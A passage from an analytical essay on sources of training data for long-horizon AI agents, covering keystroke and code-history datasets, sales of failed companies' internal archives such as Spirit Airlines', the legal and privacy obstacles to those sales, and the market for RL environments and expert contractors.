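Papers have even shorter histories. On arXiv, the site where many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their papers, authors can replace a paper, but the earlier versions stay public. Most papers have only one version, and most of the rest have two or three. Later versions tend to correct errors, add references or experiments, and respond to reviewers. An author who finds a fatal mistake can withdraw the paper, usually with a sentence explaining why. By the time the first version appears, the research is essentially finished, and the authors have chosen the question, dropped the experiments that failed and settled on an argument. A few traces of the earlier work survive by accident, because authors upload the paper's source file and sometimes leave old paragraphs in it, marked so that they don't print.

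### Recording every keystroke of a paper

In *ScholaWrite*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2025) object to studying writing through preprint versions because the versions miss how a manuscript developed. They recruited ten computer science graduate students who were writing conference papers in Overleaf, an online editor, and recorded their typing with a browser extension for four months. The resulting dataset contains 61,504 small edits to five papers, all of which later appeared as preprints.

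Across the five projects, the writers added about 119,000 words and deleted about half as many, roughly 63,000. Deletions were 68% of additions in one project and 30% in another. Preprint versions would show almost none of this editing.

The researchers also labelled each edit with one of 15 intentions. Producing text accounted for 57% of the edits, revision for about a quarter, and planning, which includes jotting down ideas and laying out sections, for just under 10%. More than half of the writing sessions mixed three or more intentions. The labels are the annotators' judgments rather than reasons the writers gave at the time. On a sample of 1,000 edits, the annotators' agreement score was 0.71 out of 1. A model trained on the labels learns an edit's apparent purpose, which may differ from the writer's reason for making it.

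Even this record covers only the writing. One edit, which the researchers give as an example of scientific correction, changes a correlation from 0.78 to 0.68. Something outside the editor must have caused this, such as a repeated analysis or the discovery of a bug, and a record of that cause would be far more useful for learning how research works than the edit is. Such corrections made up 0.7% of edits. The recordings also leave out most of the co-authors. In four of the projects, the extension recorded one author out of three or four, and in the fifth, nine out of 18.

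Le and colleagues report that language models fine-tuned on the data got better at predicting a writer's next intention. When the models wrote papers step by step, they alternated between planning, drafting and revising in a more human-like way, although their text was still weaker than human writing. This is modest evidence that models can learn how people move between stages of work from fine-grained records, but five papers from one university department are too few to show much more.

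### Training on code histories

Google's DIDACT project, which the company described in 2023, trained a model on logs from its own engineers' tools. The logs covered edits, build errors, reviewers' comments and the fixes that followed. Given the state of the code and a goal, such as resolving a comment, the model learned to predict the engineer's next action. When the researchers had it predict a series of edits to an empty file, it first wrote a small working skeleton and then gradually added features. A model trained only on finished files would more naturally write from top to bottom. DIDACT's tasks were mostly small, though, and few other organisations have logs like Google's.

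*daVinci-Dev* (2026) notes that a commit history shows which files changed, but not how the developer found them, what else the developer read, or how test results shaped the next edit. The project tried to reconstruct some of this missing information for about ten million merged public pull requests. Each training example contains the original problem report if there is one, the full text of the relevant files, a summary, and then each commit's edits in their original order. A language model wrote the summaries and expanded uninformative commit messages.

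This produced 68.6 billion tokens, or roughly 7,000 per pull request. The researchers chose the "relevant" files by checking which ones the developers ended up changing. The developer in these examples therefore always opens the right file, which is also a fault of histories invented from a finished product. The filters also removed every example longer than 32,000 tokens, and the larger of the two collections includes only pull requests that change one to five Python files. Most long projects would fail at least one of these criteria.

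To supply the missing test results, the researchers had an agent attempt tasks based on real pull requests, in working copies of the software. Its roughly 74,000 attempts, a quarter of which passed the tests, added 3.1 billion tokens. The researchers used this material for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, on two open Qwen2.5 models. They then fine-tuned the models on two sets of agent trajectories, the older public collection SWE-smith and their own agent's successful attempts. They tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real bug reports.

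| Model size and fine-tuning data | No mid-training | Pull requests | Pull requests and agent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion, SWE-smith | 34.8% | 39.5% | not reported |
| 32 billion, own agent's successes | 53.0% | 54.1% | 56.1% |
| 72 billion, SWE-smith | 38.0% | 46.4% | not reported |
| 72 billion, own agent's successes | 56.6% | 58.2% | 58.5% |

Mid-training on pull requests raised scores by five to eight points when the fine-tuning data was weak, and by less than two when it was strong. On 500 tasks, a difference of one or two points could easily be chance. With the stronger fine-tuning, models mid-trained on the Python pull requests alone (41.9 billion tokens) scored 52.9% and 56.5%, slightly below the models that had skipped mid-training.

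Pull requests helped more when models got no fine-tuning. The larger model scored 47.1% after mid-training on the agent's attempts alone, and adding the Python pull requests raised its score to 54.8%. So the histories teach a model something useful, but it can learn much of the same from a modest number of good agent trajectories.

It's also unclear whether the order of events is what makes this data useful. None of the reported comparisons trains a model on the same pull requests with the commits squashed together. The closest comparison is with Kimi-Dev, an earlier model whose developers used about 150 billion tokens and taught finding files and editing them as separate exercises. Kimi-Dev scored about 46% after fine-tuning on SWE-smith, and the 72-billion-parameter model here scored almost the same with less than half the data. Keeping the steps of a task together therefore seems efficient,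 but this doesn't show that models learn from developers' changes of mind.

### Chains of pull requests

A single pull request seldom covers a whole project. One adds a feature, a later one fixes a bug in it, and a third extends it. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) joins such pull requests into longer tasks. It draws on 61,810 pull requests from nine established projects, including the scientific libraries NumPy and SciPy, and links up to five into a chain where one explicitly cites another in its commit messages or review comments.

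For each pull request in a chain, a language model wrote a task description. It explains the problem and the part of the code involved but withholds the details of the solution. An agent then worked through the chain in order, having also received an overview of the whole chain at the start. The agent was GLM-4.6, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The code it had in front of it at the start of stage t was

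S_t = B_t ⊕ Δ_{t−1}

where B_t is the real project's code at that stage, Δ_{t−1} is the set of changes the agent had made so far, and ⊕ means applying those changes to the code. The agent therefore had to live with its own earlier work, including its mistakes. One complication is that the real code at a later stage would normally include the human developers' version of the earlier change as well, and the researchers don't explain how they reconciled the two.

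After each attempt, GLM-4.6 also scored the agent's changes against the human ones on a scale from 0 to 1, accepting different code that did the same job. If an attempt scored below 0.8, the agent received written comments and could revise it up to three times. The researchers discarded attempts that still fell short. They fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on the remaining 239 trajectories, which averaged 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls.

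The headline result is on Toolathlon, a test of agents on 108 tasks that involve many software tools. The score rose from 15.7% to 23.1%, or from 17 successes to 25, a relative gain of 47%. The table gives the scores on all six tests, in per cent, for GLM-4.6 after training on different data. τ²-bench tests customer service in two industries, DS-1000 covers data-science code, and SciCode covers scientific programming.

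| Training data | Examples | SWE-bench Verified | Toolathlon | DS-1000 | τ²-bench retail | τ²-bench airline | SciCode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.8 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 67.5 | 62.0 | 6.2 | 44.1 |
| SWE-smith | 66,000 | 40.4 | 9.3 | 47.0 | 58.6 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 37.3 |
| CC-Bench | 260 | 61.8 | 0.0 | 52.6 | 69.7 | 60.5 | 16.9 | 43.6 |
| Single pull requests | 2,786 | 16.6 | 12.0 | 39.6 | 59.0 | 46.5 | 15.4 | 31.5 |
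| Pull requests adjacent in time | 600 | 61.6 | 21.3 | 54.1 | 47.2 | 52.5 | 18.5 | 42.5 |
| Linked pull requests | 239 | 63.2 | 23.1 | 52.6 | 70.7 | 59.7 | 15.4 | 47.5 |

The linked chains have the best average, but the paper's claim that they beat the outside datasets on every test is wrong. CC-Bench, a set of 260 trajectories from other agents, ties with the chains on DS-1000 and does better on the airline tasks and SciCode. Training on the chains also left the airline score below the untrained model's and hardly changed the DS-1000 score.

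Training on single pull requests, the comparison case, cut the SWE-bench score from 60.8% to 16.6%. The researchers conclude that single pull requests lack the development across stages that a model needs to learn from. However, the single-request set also differs in the number and length of its examples, and a drop that large suggests something was wrong with the data. In a separate experiment, training on 1,181 unfiltered trajectories reduced the score to 9.0%.

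Training on pull requests that merely followed each other in time is a better test of whether the links matter. On Toolathlon, it led to 23 successes, compared with 25 for linked pull requests. Results on the retail tasks were far worse without the links, so the links may help with some kinds of work, but the gain on Toolathlon doesn't depend on them much.

More data didn't reliably help either. After training on 1,181 trajectories that had passed the filter, the Toolathlon score was 14.4%, lower than with no training, and the retail score fell as well. The researchers also trained three smaller Qwen models on the 239 trajectories, and their average scores rose by about one point or less. The results seem to depend heavily on which examples are used and which model is trained.

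The human history contributes to these trajectories only the tasks, their order and the answers that the judge checks against. The searching, reasoning, mistakes and repairs all come from GLM-4.6. One advantage is that the gains can't come from copying a stronger model. But the experiment doesn't test whether a model can learn from the way people ran their projects, since almost nothing about that reached the training data. The agent also had an overview of everything it would be asked to do and a reviewer with access to the answer, neither of which a team has in the middle of a project.

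Chains of linked pull requests preserve mistakes that survived review. If the note-taking team had released the first design and replaced it two months later, a chain would include the flawed version, the complaints and the replacement. But the engineer caught the flaw on day 7, before anyone else saw the code, so a chain would begin with the version that worked. Chains therefore offer much more practice at repairing what a team has already accepted than at noticing in time that a plan is failing.

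The trajectories are also short. The pull requests in a chain may be months apart, but the trajectory omits that time and contains 116 tool calls. At the rate Negara's developers ran tests, the engineer would have made about six times that many test runs in three weeks. The researchers stopped at five pull requests because GLM-4.6 failed too often on longer chains. Lengthening the average trajectory from 59,000 to 85,000 tokens improved some scores by up to 8% in relative terms, so longer chains might be worth having. Today's stronger agents could probably complete them, but the method would still yield only examples of work that some agent can already finish.

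## Company records, and the legal and commercial barriers to using them

A company's other systems hold much of what git leaves out. Employees report problems in a ticketing tool, argue about the cause in chat, tell customers about the fix by email and keep plans in shared documents. Most of these systems attach a name and a time to every entry, so anyone with access to all of them could assemble something close to a project record. Outsiders rarely get that access. The best-known exception is Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. A US regulator published its email in 2003, and researchers still use a version with about half a million messages, but it lacks the tickets and code that would show what many of the messages were about.

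### One fault in five systems

*报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows an ordinary IT fault through four systems. An employee can't log in to a website, and somebody opens a ticket. Engineers discuss the cause on Slack, a workplace chat service. The solution is in an email, and the code change is on GitHub. The table shows the same trail with invented details and adds a fifth system, the company's shared documents.

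| System | What it contains | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket, 9:05 | An employee in Lyon can't log in to the expenses site. | The problem as a user saw it |
| Chat, 9:20–11:10 | One engineer suspects the password and resets it, which changes nothing. Another notices that everyone with the problem joined after March. | A wrong guess, and the clue that led to the right one |
| GitHub, 11:40 | A one-line change to how the site reads staff numbers, with the ticket's number in the message | The fix |
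| Email, 12:00 | The engineer asks 60 recent starters to try again. Two reply that it still fails. | Whether the fix worked |
| Document, a week later | A page on setting up new staff, with a warning that staff numbers now have seven digits | What the team learned |

If this company published its code, outsiders would see only the third row. Training on all five rows would also show a model that a reasonable guess failed and what the engineers did next, provided the rows stay linked. Without those links, a reader couldn't tell which fix the two replies on the last login attempt refer to.

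The same systems would record much of the three weeks of work on the note-taking feature. On day 7 the engineer might have written in chat that a paragraph had vanished and that the laptops' clocks were probably the cause. The calendar would show the meeting on day 8, but not what the colleague said about phone users, unless somebody recorded it.

A company archive records what people told each other in writing, which is far more than the public has but less than a full project record. Speech is probably the largest gap, since two people at neighbouring desks can settle a design in five minutes without writing anything down. People also leave reasons unwritten, and few say in chat that they have wasted most of a day. Reading code and running tests leave no record in these systems either. Many companies also delete old messages on a schedule, partly to limit what an opponent in a lawsuit can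 demand.

### The trade in 2026

Startups that are closing have begun to sell these archives. SimpleClosure, a US business that winds startups down, added data sales in April 2026 through a platform called Asset Hub. It had handled over 150 deals by October and expected to return more than $10 million to startups by the end of the year, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. One founder received about $25,000 for his codebase and expected about $15,000 more for the files and messages.

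heise online's *Lucrative internal data* gives a typical price of $10,000 to $100,000 per archive. Some fetch more. The transcription company cielo24 sold 13 years of Slack messages, emails and tickets for several hundred thousand dollars, as 虎嗅网's *公司倒闭后，如何靠卖员工数据赚钱* (2026) reports. Its explanation for why closed companies dominate the trade is that a running business has secrets, staff and customers to protect, while one in liquidation mainly has creditors to pay.

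Buyers are now also approaching businesses that are still operating. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, offered the startup Warmly up to $300,000 for its chats, code history, task lists, files and meeting transcripts eight days after Warmly announced that a larger company was buying it. Warmly's chief executive refused this and several similar offers, 凤凰网 reports. In November WIRED described brokers' pitches to companies with fees from $350,000 to $1.8 million, and one email that mentioned a possible $2 million. The brokers also told companies that AI labs had spent over $45 billion on private data, according to a second summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), but brokers benefit from making the market sound large. IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* (2026) reports that employees often don't know about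 such sales.

Handshake, a job-search company that also recruits people to train AI, has offered to buy a journalist's records of whole projects. Jules Roscoe describes the offer in Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes*. Handshake wanted single stories "followed all the way through", from the pitch and notes to the drafts, the editor's changes and any correction. It offered $1,000 for each set of at least fifty documents, which it said it would use to test AI on real professional work. At that price, the records of the 120-hour note-taking project would cost a buyer about $8 per hour of the engineer's work. Roscoe saw no ethical case for accepting.

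It is still unclear whether the data is worth buying. MIT Technology Review noted that no company has released tests comparing training on such records with the alternatives, so buyers are paying based on what they hope the data will be worth. Quality also varies a lot. Nick Heiner, who leads work on RL environments at the data company Surge AI, says that one company's Slack history can be worth more than another's Slack, email and calendars together.

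### The Spirit Airlines sale

The largest publicly known deal involves Spirit Airlines, a low-cost US carrier that stopped flying in May 2026. Its archive holds about 100 million emails, 500 million Microsoft Teams messages and nearly 38 million stored files. Airways, an aviation magazine, reports that the court's list of assets also includes 516 code repositories with about 30 million lines of code. At an auction on August 14, Google bid $10 million and Mercor bid $7.5 million, according to PPC Land (2026). Google's bid works out to about 1.67 cents per email or Teams message, if the files and code are left out.

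The original contract gave Google a good deal of control over how Spirit protected its staff's privacy. *Spirit Airlines data* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google could choose the firm that removed personal details, would pay for its work and could comment on it. The contract also required "referential integrity", meaning that records about the same person or thing must still match after personal details are removed. For example, an engineer who becomes Person 4071 in the chats must also be Person 4071 in the emails.

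The flight attendants' union objected that the contract protected consumers' information but not employees', Gizmodo reported. Captain Compliance's *Google Bids $10 Million for Spirit Airlines’ Internal Data to Train AI* describes the union's other argument, that the preserved links could let somebody reconstruct information about individuals. Google told Fortune (2026) that it would receive no personal information. The pilots' union wanted some safety records to stay confidential even without names. Shao's *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid* (2026) reports that Micro1 offered $12.5 million and extra privacy promises in September, and that its filing mentioned more than 50 other data purchases in the previous 45 days.

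A federal bankruptcy judge, Sean Lane, approved the sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google on November 17, still for $10 million. Smalley (2026), *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, lists the stricter terms Google had agreed to by then. The sale excludes employees' medical data, drug and alcohol test results, identification documents, and safety and disciplinary records. Google may not try to identify anyone, and an independent assessor, chosen with the union's help, must review the cleaned data. Airways' *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data* reports that the revised process is still meant to preserve links between the remaining records, and that the union withdrew its objection on condition that the court's order matched these terms.

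The archive is probably an uneven source of project records, because much of an airline's work consists of short routine tasks, such as filling a shift or rebooking a crew. The work behind the 516 repositories is more promising, if Google can connect the code to the discussions about it. Excluding the airline's safety records protects people, but it also removes some of the company's most careful written reasoning about failure, since staff use those records to work out what went wrong and why.

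### Secrets, promises and copyright

In the US, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects valuable information only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty of confidence loses the property right in it. A company that sells its records can make the buyer promise confidentiality. But the buyer may want to use them to train a model for millions of users, and models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data, so secrets could reach people who made no such promise.

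A closing company may be willing to give up its own secrets, but its archive will also contain those of its suppliers and customers. They share plans, prices and code under non-disclosure agreements, which usually forbid the recipient to pass them on. A running business that breaks such an agreement risks a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. A bankrupt one risks less, because the injured party may have to share whatever money is left with the other creditors.

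Customer contracts can also restrict the use of company records. Many software companies promise never to train AI on their customers' data, which Forethought calls the winning pitch in sales to businesses today. A company that has made this promise can't freely sell support tickets containing customers' files. The US Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken privacy promise as a deceptive practice under Section 5 of the FTC Act, and it warned in 2024 that quietly changing the terms may also be illegal. In Europe, Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a supplier that handles personal data on a customer's behalf to use it only on the customer's instructions. AI providers also make promises about their users' logs.

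Copyright is a smaller obstacle when a company sells what its employees wrote, because US law treats this as "work made for hire" and the employer owns it. For the same reason, workers who upload old projects to a data company may be handing over files that belong to a former employer. Startups often use freelancers, who normally keep the copyright in their work unless they sign it over in writing (Supreme Court, *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, 1989). A company's archive will also contain customers' emails and attached reports that the company never owned. A buyer could argue that training on this material is fair use under Section 107 of the Copyright Act, but the outcome depends on the facts of each case, and the confidentiality agreements would still apply.

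### Personal data in US bankruptcies

In 2000 the failed online shop Toysmart tried to sell its customer list after promising never to share it. The Federal Trade Commission sued, and a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 so that Toysmart would destroy the list. Congress responded in 2005 by amending Section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code. A bankrupt company whose privacy policy prohibits transferring personal information can now sell that information only if the sale fits the policy, or if a court approves the sale after appointing a consumer privacy ombudsman to examine it.

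This rule does little to protect staff, because the Code's definition of personal information covers only what people give a company when they obtain a product or service for personal, family or household use. That includes a passenger's address but not a mechanic's ten years of messages to colleagues. This helps explain why Spirit's employees had to bargain through their union for protections the first contract had already given customers.

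No federal law bans the sales, but state law sometimes goes further. California's Consumer Privacy Act has covered employees since 2023 and lets them tell a large employer not to sell their personal information, though it exempts data that no longer identifies anyone. In MIT Technology Review's report, the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa argues that employers should need express consent, and the attorney Greg Ewing calls the data "legally radioactive". The workers who wrote the messages seldom get a share of the money, which usually goes to creditors and investors.

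### European law and works councils

The GDPR makes it considerably harder for companies to sell their records as training data. A company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, and Article 5 restricts later uses that are incompatible with the purpose for which it collected the data. An employer that kept emails to run its business would struggle to show that training someone else's AI is compatible with that purpose. Consent is a weak legal basis because employees may not feel free to refuse.

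A company that buys another company's records can also take on the legal problems of using them. *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX has discussed buying the records of failed startups to train its Grok models. The talks are informal and may lead to nothing. Since April 2025, Ireland's data protection regulator has been investigating whether it was lawful to process Europeans' public posts to train Grok. Using private company records may raise stronger objections.

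Many European employers also need their staff's agreement. In Germany, Section 87(1) of the Works Constitution Act gives works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees, a say over any technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *K GmbH* (2024) that an agreement with the council doesn't override the GDPR. In that case, a German employer had sent staff data, including details the agreement didn't cover, to its American parent company to test new personnel software. The employee who sued eventually won €200. Such awards could add up if thousands of employees sued, and regulators can impose far larger fines.

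Anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, so buyers have a strong incentive to claim that their data is anonymous. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that data with the names replaced might not count as personal data for a recipient with no realistic way to identify people. The company that sends the data may still have to tell those people that it is sharing it. European regulators said in 2024 that they can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

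### Removing names

De-identification usually means deleting phone numbers and addresses and replacing each name with a code. People remain recognisable from what they do. Spirit had about 17,000 employees when it closed, so picking one out takes

log₂ 17,000 ≈ 14 bits

of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits a group in half. Suppose 60 of them planned maintenance and a fifth of those worked in Detroit. That leaves 12 people, and a message that mentions coming back from parental leave in June may leave only one. The letter that 121 members of Congress sent about the Spirit deal raised this danger, as Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data*, reports.

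Linked records make it easier to identify people, because each message by Person 4071 adds to what a reader knows about that person. Breaking the links would improve privacy but leave the buyer with disconnected fragments. Blurring details would also make the records less useful. In the login fault, for example, the engineers' deduction relied on the fact that everyone with the problem had joined after March. A careful cleaner might well remove joining dates because they help to identify people, and the deduction would then make no sense.

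Checking the result is also hard. Micro1 offered to let an independent reviewer examine a 1% sample of Spirit's cleaned records. If a revealing detail had survived in 50 records, a random 1% sample would have about a 40% chance of including any of them (1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.4). Contracts that forbid the buyer to identify anyone, as Google's does, reduce the danger only while the buyer keeps control of the data. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a privacy startup, told Smalley that whenever people copy, license or breach such a data set, somebody finds a way to connect the separate pieces of information.

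### Employers that record their own staff

An employer can avoid some of these problems by recording its own people and training its own model. Press reports in 2026 described Meta recording its employees' computer use for this purpose. A screen recording would capture details that chat and tickets miss, such as which files an engineer opened on day 7, how often the tests ran, and the hours spent on the laptops' clocks. It would still miss conversations in the corridor, and people may behave differently when they know they are being recorded.

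Forethought estimates that 1,000 people recording their screens and wearing cameras for four months would provide about 300 years of experience of a job. In that time, 1,000 engineers could each finish five projects the length of the note-taking feature, producing about 5,000 project records. AI companies are in an especially good position to record AI research, because the work happens in their own offices and they can study what their models get wrong there.

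US law on monitoring employees is fairly permissive, and some states mainly require employers to give notice. New York, for example, has required written notice of electronic monitoring since 2022. Germany is much stricter. Its Federal Labour Court ruled in 2017 that an employer couldn't use evidence from software that logged an employee's keystrokes, because the employer had installed it without a concrete suspicion of serious misconduct. Collecting data to train AI has a different purpose, but it would require recording many employees whom nobody suspects of misconduct.

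### Whether companies would sell their advantage

Even if every legal problem were solved, companies might refuse to sell their records. A company's records may contain whatever makes it better than its competitors, and an AI developer that buys the records can sell a model trained on them to those competitors.

Forethought has two replies. The first is that a developer could pay a company more than it ever expects to earn, perhaps in the developer's shares, because a model trained on many companies' records would be worth more to the whole economy than the records are to any one company. The second, which Forethought finds more convincing, is that the developer could train a model on the company's records for that company's exclusive use, so the company keeps its advantage. Forethought admits that executives might want to keep running their own business, hold out for more money or distrust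 the developer, and that their staff might resist being replaced. But it expects that in competitive industries, once one company has adopted AI, the others will find it hard to refuse.

These replies concern a later period, after AI has become far better at learning from a few examples. Forethought says the gains from such deals are much smaller today and finds it unsurprising that companies don't sell. Current prices support this. Spirit's revenue averaged about $13.7 million a day in 2024, and its whole archive sold for less than that. A healthy company of that size has little reason to risk its secrets for such a sum.

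Exclusive models also offer only limited help with long projects. An exclusive model would give one company an agent that knows how its own projects run, but what the agent learned would stay within that company. A developer that wants a general agent needs records it can use to train models for all its customers.

An AI developer doesn't need any particular company's records. A drug company's data on failed compounds may be irreplaceable, but many organisations know how to notice that a design is failing and change course. Records from a few hundred willing sellers might be enough to teach a model that skill, even if every market leader refused to sell. It is harder to know whether the willing sellers' records are good examples to learn from.

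### Learning from companies that failed

Most of the sellers so far are companies that have closed. Their archives include abandoned designs and cancelled products that nobody wrote up, which could correct the bias towards success in published accounts of projects. But the archives are biased too, because most come from small, young software companies, and many of the projects stop halfway because the money ran out. Records from the last few months may be especially unrepresentative, since staff were leaving and managers were cutting whatever they could.

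A company can fail even if its employees work well. Tally, a US financial technology startup, raised $172 million and was once valued at $855 million, but closed in 2024 when it couldn't raise more, though its engineers may have been excellent. Other startups fail because they spend two years building something few people want, and a model that learns to imitate their teams may also learn to ignore signs of weak demand.

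An archive often shows how decisions turned out, so a developer could use it to sort the good ones from the bad. For example, support tickets will show whether complaints doubled after a release. The sorting takes a lot of judgment, however, because the outcome of a decision doesn't always reflect how sensible it was.

The bias matters less if developers don't train models to copy the employees. Surge AI uses company data to build RL environments, where the old messages and files serve only as the setting. An agent can learn in a badly run company's environment without imitating its managers, though most of its practice would still be in settings that resemble a small software startup.

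## Paying people to record their work, and the market for training environments

A developer that can't get records of past projects, or doesn't trust them, can pay professionals to make new ones. It then chooses who does the work and what to record, and it can get everyone's consent in advance. Data companies such as Mercor, Surge, Turing and Handshake recruit the experts and deliver the results. But AI developers seem to spend more on training environments, where models practice tasks, than on recordings of people working.

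### Demonstrations, graded tasks and simulated workplaces

A developer could pay for three kinds of training material based on the note-taking feature. The first is a recorded demonstration, with fifteen days of the engineer's screen and an explanation of each decision. The second is a task with a grader, which includes the old code, the request for offline editing, and tests that check whether two laptops can edit the same note without losing text. The third is a simulated workplace, with copies of the team's chat, ticketing tool and inbox, and invented colleagues who answer questions and pass on complaints.

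Copying a demonstration can teach a model an approach it would never have tried, but the demonstration shows only the route the expert took. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article on data companies, reports that many suppliers still deliver static material of this kind, in which a person has worked through the task and marked every step in advance. The material doesn't show what would happen if the model took a different step.

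A model trained through RL on graded tasks learns which of its own approaches work, but it doesn't learn about approaches it never tried. A simulated workplace also has graders, but there the model's actions change its surroundings. In 虎嗅网's example, the only instruction is a boss's message about wanting to see someone in Shanghai next week, and the model has to search chats, emails and a calendar to find out whom and when. Each email it sends must change the state of the simulated company, and the software must undo all changes before the next attempt. Grading is also laborious, and experts break some tasks into more than a hundred scoring criteria.

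Training environments are used mainly for RL, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs in early 2026 for Epoch AI's newsletter. Buyers can also reuse an environment, since one copy of a spreadsheet program can host hundreds of tasks. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) describe copies of websites as a one-time purchase that labs reuse for later models, while feeding the logs of earlier attempts back into training. Those logs are demonstrations too, although they show a model's work rather than a person's. To turn a demonstration into an environment, somebody would have to rebuild all the software around it.

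Recordings have an advantage on tasks that models nearly always fail. RL learns by comparing attempts that score differently, so Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks on which a model succeeds at least 2% or 3% of the time. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has about a 73% chance of containing a success (1 − 0.98^64 ≈ 0.73). At 0.1%, the chance is 6%, and the model learns nothing from most batches. Supervised fine-tuning needs only one good trajectory, which a person can supply. A startup founder also said that labs behind the frontier lean towards fine-tuning because large-scale RL is hard to run, so the preference for environments partly reflects what the richest labs are equipped to do.

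Simulated workplaces can already reproduce some of what happens on a long project. Kourabi and Patel describe combining copies of Slack, a browser and a code editor, then messaging the model halfway through to ask for a different feature. This is a crude version of day 8 that requires no record of a real project, though somebody still has to decide what counts as a good response. The simulated projects were short, however. One founder told Barber and Denain that long tasks were the future direction, and gave the example of working through several browser tabs before submitting something.

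### Prices and spending

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but that is rare. The software in which the tasks are performed costs extra. Kourabi and Patel estimate about $20,000 for a copy of an ordinary website, while one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones.

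Bug-fixing tasks can be much cheaper to make, because public pull requests often come with tests. One automated pipeline, SWE-rebench, started with 450,000 pull requests and used a language model to work out how to install each program. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the developer's change and passed afterwards, which left 21,336 tasks, or about 5%. Kourabi and Patel report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Projects whose goals change in the second week have no comparable source of ready-made tests.

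Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks, argues that labs should pay more for each one. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate what a lab spends on computing for a single task over its lifetime:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts × 5 training runs = $2,400

They conclude that a lab would be foolish to save money by using a $100 task. This is a vendor's estimate, and some of its assumptions look high. The $15 per million tokens was the price xAI charged customers for output from Grok 4, which may include a profit. The 500,000 tokens were a forecast for the following year, and typical tasks at the time took about 100,000. The formula gives $7.50 per attempt, whereas Ryan Greenblatt, in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (Redwood Research, 2025), guesses $0.10 to $1 for a long attempt at a software task. It still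 seems reasonable to spend an amount on good tasks comparable to their computing cost, and Greenblatt accepts this too.

Spending has grown quickly. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the next year. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*, reports that Mercor's valuation doubled to $20 billion in just over a year. Mercor's chief executive says its annualized revenue, which covers all the expert work it sells, passed $2 billion in June 2026. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, says Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that had spent two years recreating hundreds of workplace applications for agents to practise in.

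Halluminate, which sells finance environments and counts four top US labs as customers, has only nine employees but reports annualized revenue in the mid-eight figures, according to Shao's *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (2026). Nvidia reportedly paid Mercor tens of millions of dollars for expert data in one quarter, though it still relies heavily on AI-generated data to train its own models (金融界, *数据标注商Mercor估值飙升至200亿美元*, 2026). Forbes put the six largest Chinese labs' spending with US data firms at about $500 million a year. Nobody has given a separate figure for environments, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

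None of these totals separates out recordings of long projects. The clearest prices for recorded work come from China, where people in the trade told 虎嗅网 that a record of a user's actions sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $140 to $420). Workplace data with the full sequence of operations can sell for about 10,000 yuan (around $1,400). Even $1,400 would buy only a few hours of a senior engineer's time in the US, so these are probably records of short tasks or by-products of work somebody else had already paid for.

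### What OpenAI has asked contractors to produce

Project Mercury, which Bloomberg revealed in October 2025, is an example of a lab paying experts directly for their work. El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload*, reports that OpenAI pays more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models in Excel for deals such as restructurings and stock-market listings. Applicants talk to a chatbot for about 20 minutes, then take tests on financial statements and modelling. Each contractor writes a prompt in simple terms, builds the financial model that answers it, and submits about one model a week. A reviewer comments, and the contractor fixes any problems before the work goes into OpenAI's systems.

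A hundred people working at that pace would produce about 5,000 models in a year. The spreadsheets would be of known quality, and the prompts would make them usable as training tasks. But El Chmouri does not say that anyone records how the bankers build them. The reviewer's comments and the fixes may preserve a little of the process, much as comments on a pull request do. As described, Project Mercury would therefore add to the supply of finished Excel models, which are already plentiful in Forethought's example of missing coverage.

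In January 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI and Handshake were also asking contractors to upload real files from current and past jobs. Each example had to pair the original request, such as a manager's instruction, with what the worker delivered. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* reports that OpenAI wanted work that had taken "hours or days+". According to OpenAI's instructions, the aim was to measure how well models perform such tasks. Hills (2026), in *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real Past Work Samples*, likewise describes the files as evaluation material.

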